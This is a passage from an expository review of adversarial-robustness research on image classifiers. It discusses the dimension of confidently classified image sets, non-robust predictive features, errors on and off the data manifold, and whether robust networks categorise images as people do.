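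In these results, dimension and robustness are associated, but there are reasons to doubt that lowering the dimension makes a network robust. Nobody changed the dimension directly, and the lower dimension could be a result of robustness. Adversarial training makes a network ignore small changes, so a search starting from noise has to make large ones. If those changes produce similar shapes each time, the samples vary in fewer directions. Also, the second network in the table resists attacks on 43% of test images, although its set for "frog" still has a participation ratio of 3,016. A network can therefore become much more robust with almost no fall in the dimension of some classes.

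The fixed confidence threshold also affects the comparison. Robust networks usually give correctly classified test images a confidence of only 60% to 70%, while ordinary networks often give 95% or more. A threshold of 90% therefore excludes most real photographs from a robust network's set but includes them in an ordinary network's. Multiplying all of a network's scores by the same number changes its confidence without changing any label. If the nine wrong labels are tied, a factor of 1.6 is enough to raise a confidence of 65% to 90%. This would enlarge the set and could change its measured dimension, but standard and robust error would stay the same.

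The sampling method also varied between networks. Salvatore and colleagues sometimes had to add noise or momentum to the search, mostly for the more robust networks. They left out networks that hide their gradients. The search failed for the dog class in one robust network and for the horse class in another.

The other prediction was that lower-dimensional sets would be further from a random image. The squared distance from the starting noise to the accepted image was about 600 for the sets of lowest dimension and close to zero for those of highest dimension. But this test isn't independent of the first, because samples that barely move from their starting noise also keep the noise's high participation ratio.

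The distances from photographs were only slightly shorter than those from noise. A squared distance of 600 is a distance of about 24, but the network with 71.07% robust accuracy still mislabels 29% of test images after perturbations no longer than 1.7. An attack only has to give a wrong label the highest score, which can take much less than 90% confidence. The distance to images that the network accepts with high confidence therefore explains little of the robust error that remains in such networks.

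Two of the same researchers, working with others, had earlier found an association in the opposite direction. In *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) searched for confidently classified images within random flat slices of the image space. A high-dimensional set should intersect even a low-dimensional slice. For example, if the search first reached 50% confidence in 40-dimensional slices, they would estimate the set's dimension as 3,072 − 40, or 3,032.

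Fort and colleagues' estimates for a well-trained CIFAR-10 network were also above 3,000. Across many networks, though, those with a higher dimension tended to be more accurate on noisy and corrupted images. The dimension also rose with the amount of training data and fell when they trained networks on random labels. Fort and colleagues used a different measure and didn't test adversarial attacks, so the two studies don't contradict each other, but they show that a lower dimension isn't a sign of robustness in general.

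### Predictive features that people don't use

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, explain adversarial examples by what networks learn from their training data. A feature, in their account, is any function h that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels of 1 and −1, it is useful if it correlates with the label:

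$$\mathbb{E}[y\,h(x)]>0$$

It is robustly useful if the correlation stays positive when an attacker changes each image:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\|\delta\|\le\rho}y\,h(x+\delta)\Big]>0$$

A non-robust feature correlates with the label when there is no attacker, but an attacker can cancel or reverse that correlation. The weak features in Tsipras and colleagues' construction are an example. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any feature that predicts the label, even one that a person could not see.

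To find out whether photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built two kinds of altered training set. They made one using an adversarially trained network. For each training image, they started from an unrelated image and changed it until the network's last layer before the output had nearly the same values for both. The new image kept the training image's features that the robust network used. Its other features came from the unrelated image, so they no longer predicted the label. An ordinary network trained on these images had good standard accuracy and substantial robust accuracy. When they used an ordinary network to construct the images instead, the network trained on them had good standard accuracy and almost no robustness.

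For the other training set, they chose a random wrong class for each image, perturbed the image slightly until an ordinary network predicted that class, and gave it that class as its label. A picture that still looked like a dog might now have the label "cat". A new network trained on these images classified unperturbed test images well. This is strong evidence that at least some adversarial perturbations exploit predictive features, meaning patterns that also help to classify real photographs, because perturbations that exploited only the first network's quirks wouldn't have helped the new network recognise real cats.

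Ilyas and colleagues don't claim that every adversarial example works this way. They cite Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples from which a new network can't learn to classify real images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in a particular network's weights.

Researchers also disagree about what the non-robust features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many of them respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful they are, since truly useful features should also be enough for learning good general representations of images.

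Salvatore and colleagues object that non-robust features alone can't explain why the whole set of accepted images has fewer dimensions in robust networks. But those features might be enough to explain it. If a network doesn't respond to faint patterns, a search starting from noise has to add large, visible ones before the network classifies the image with high confidence, so the samples no longer look like noise.

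### Errors on and off the data manifold

Ordinary training tests a network only on images like those in its training set, so the labels it gives other images may be almost arbitrary. The data manifold is the set of images that the source of the data can produce. Nobody can say exactly which photographs belong to it, so Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, created a dataset whose manifold they knew exactly.

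Each of their 60-by-60-pixel images shows a curve, and the task is to say whether the curve crosses itself. In the version they analysed, a list of 1,200 numbers determines the curve, and a program computes the correct label from its shape. An attacker can therefore change either the pixels, which usually takes the image off the manifold, or the 1,200 numbers, which always produces another valid curve.

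They trained a network on 66 million of these images and measured its accuracy under both attacks:

| Training and attack | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary training, no attack | 98.75% |
| Ordinary training, pixels changed by ℓ2 length 0.15 | 12.86% |
| Ordinary training, most damaging change to the curve | 94.8% |
| Training on noise with σ = 0.08, pixels changed by 0.15 | 92.84% |

Restricting the attacker to valid curves reduced the error from 87% to 5%. The sizes of the two attacks are in different units, so they aren't directly comparable, but Kindermans and Staats tried nine sizes of change to the curve and reported the result for the most damaging one. They also recomputed the true label after each change, so if a change made a curve cross itself, classifying it as self-crossing didn't count as an error.

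Training on noisy images, which in effect thickens the manifold, removed 92% of the errors under the pixel attack. Most of the remaining errors were on curves close to the true boundary between the classes, where a person might also hesitate. Under the same attack, the ordinary network made mistakes just as often on easy curves as on those near the boundary.

This is good evidence that most adversarial errors on this task come from leaving the data manifold. It doesn't rule out non-robust features as a cause, because training on noise also makes a network less likely to use faint patterns. The ordinary network had already been trained on far more images than ImageNet contains, all correctly labeled, so more clean data alone probably won't eliminate adversarial examples.

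The remedy may not work as well for photographs. Ford and colleagues found that networks trained on noise still misclassified many new noisy CIFAR-10 images. Kindermans and Staats found that a noise-trained network's accuracy on curves drawn at 120 by 120 pixels fell to 88.52% when they doubled the length of the attack to keep the change per pixel the same. They expect the method to need more data as images get larger.

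### Whether robust networks categorize as people do

The recognisable animals in Salvatore and colleagues' samples suggest that robust networks might categorise images more as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, using images that different robust networks assign, with high confidence, to different classes.

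The experiment used four ImageNet networks with robust accuracies between 42.2% and 62.3% at the usual radius of 4/255. For each image, two of the networks and two different classes were chosen, such as "lion" and "race car". The inputs of an image generator were then searched for a picture that one network would confidently classify as a lion and the other as a race car. The generator kept the pictures from turning into noise, and the search didn't need gradients. Six pairs of networks, 56 ordered pairs of classes and three images for each combination gave 1,008 images.

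Sixty people each judged 168 of these images by choosing between the two classes, so every image received ten judgments. The table shows how often different predictions matched an individual person's choice:

| Prediction | Agreement with a person's choice |
| --- | --- |
| Each of the four networks, on images made to divide it from another | 48.6% to 51.3% |
| Majority of the other people, on the same images | 85.0% to 86.8% |
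| Each of the four networks, on images made for other pairs | 64.6% to 72.0% |
| 17 other robust networks, on all images | 60.7% to 73.2% |

The average in the first row had to be 50%, because the two networks always gave opposite answers and a person could agree with only one of them. One network could still have matched people's answers much more often than the others, but none did. When Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose categories matched one network's, its answers matched theirs about 86% of the time on the images made to target it. The networks did no better on images where all ten people agreed, so ambiguous images don't explain the result.

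The 17 other networks provide a fairer estimate of how often robust networks disagree with people, because the search didn't target them. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Reznik and colleagues found no significant correlation between these networks' robust accuracy and their agreement with people.

All of these images were chosen because robust networks disagreed about them, so the same networks would probably agree with people much more often on ordinary photographs. The study also didn't include ordinary networks, so it can't show whether adversarial training improves agreement with people. People tended to agree with the robust network when it disagreed with an ordinary one in earlier work by Golan and colleagues on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

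The disagreement is consistent with the networks' low robust error, which depends only on the labels they give to images within a small radius of test photographs. Most of the generated images are probably far outside that radius, where adversarial training doesn't directly constrain a network's category boundaries.
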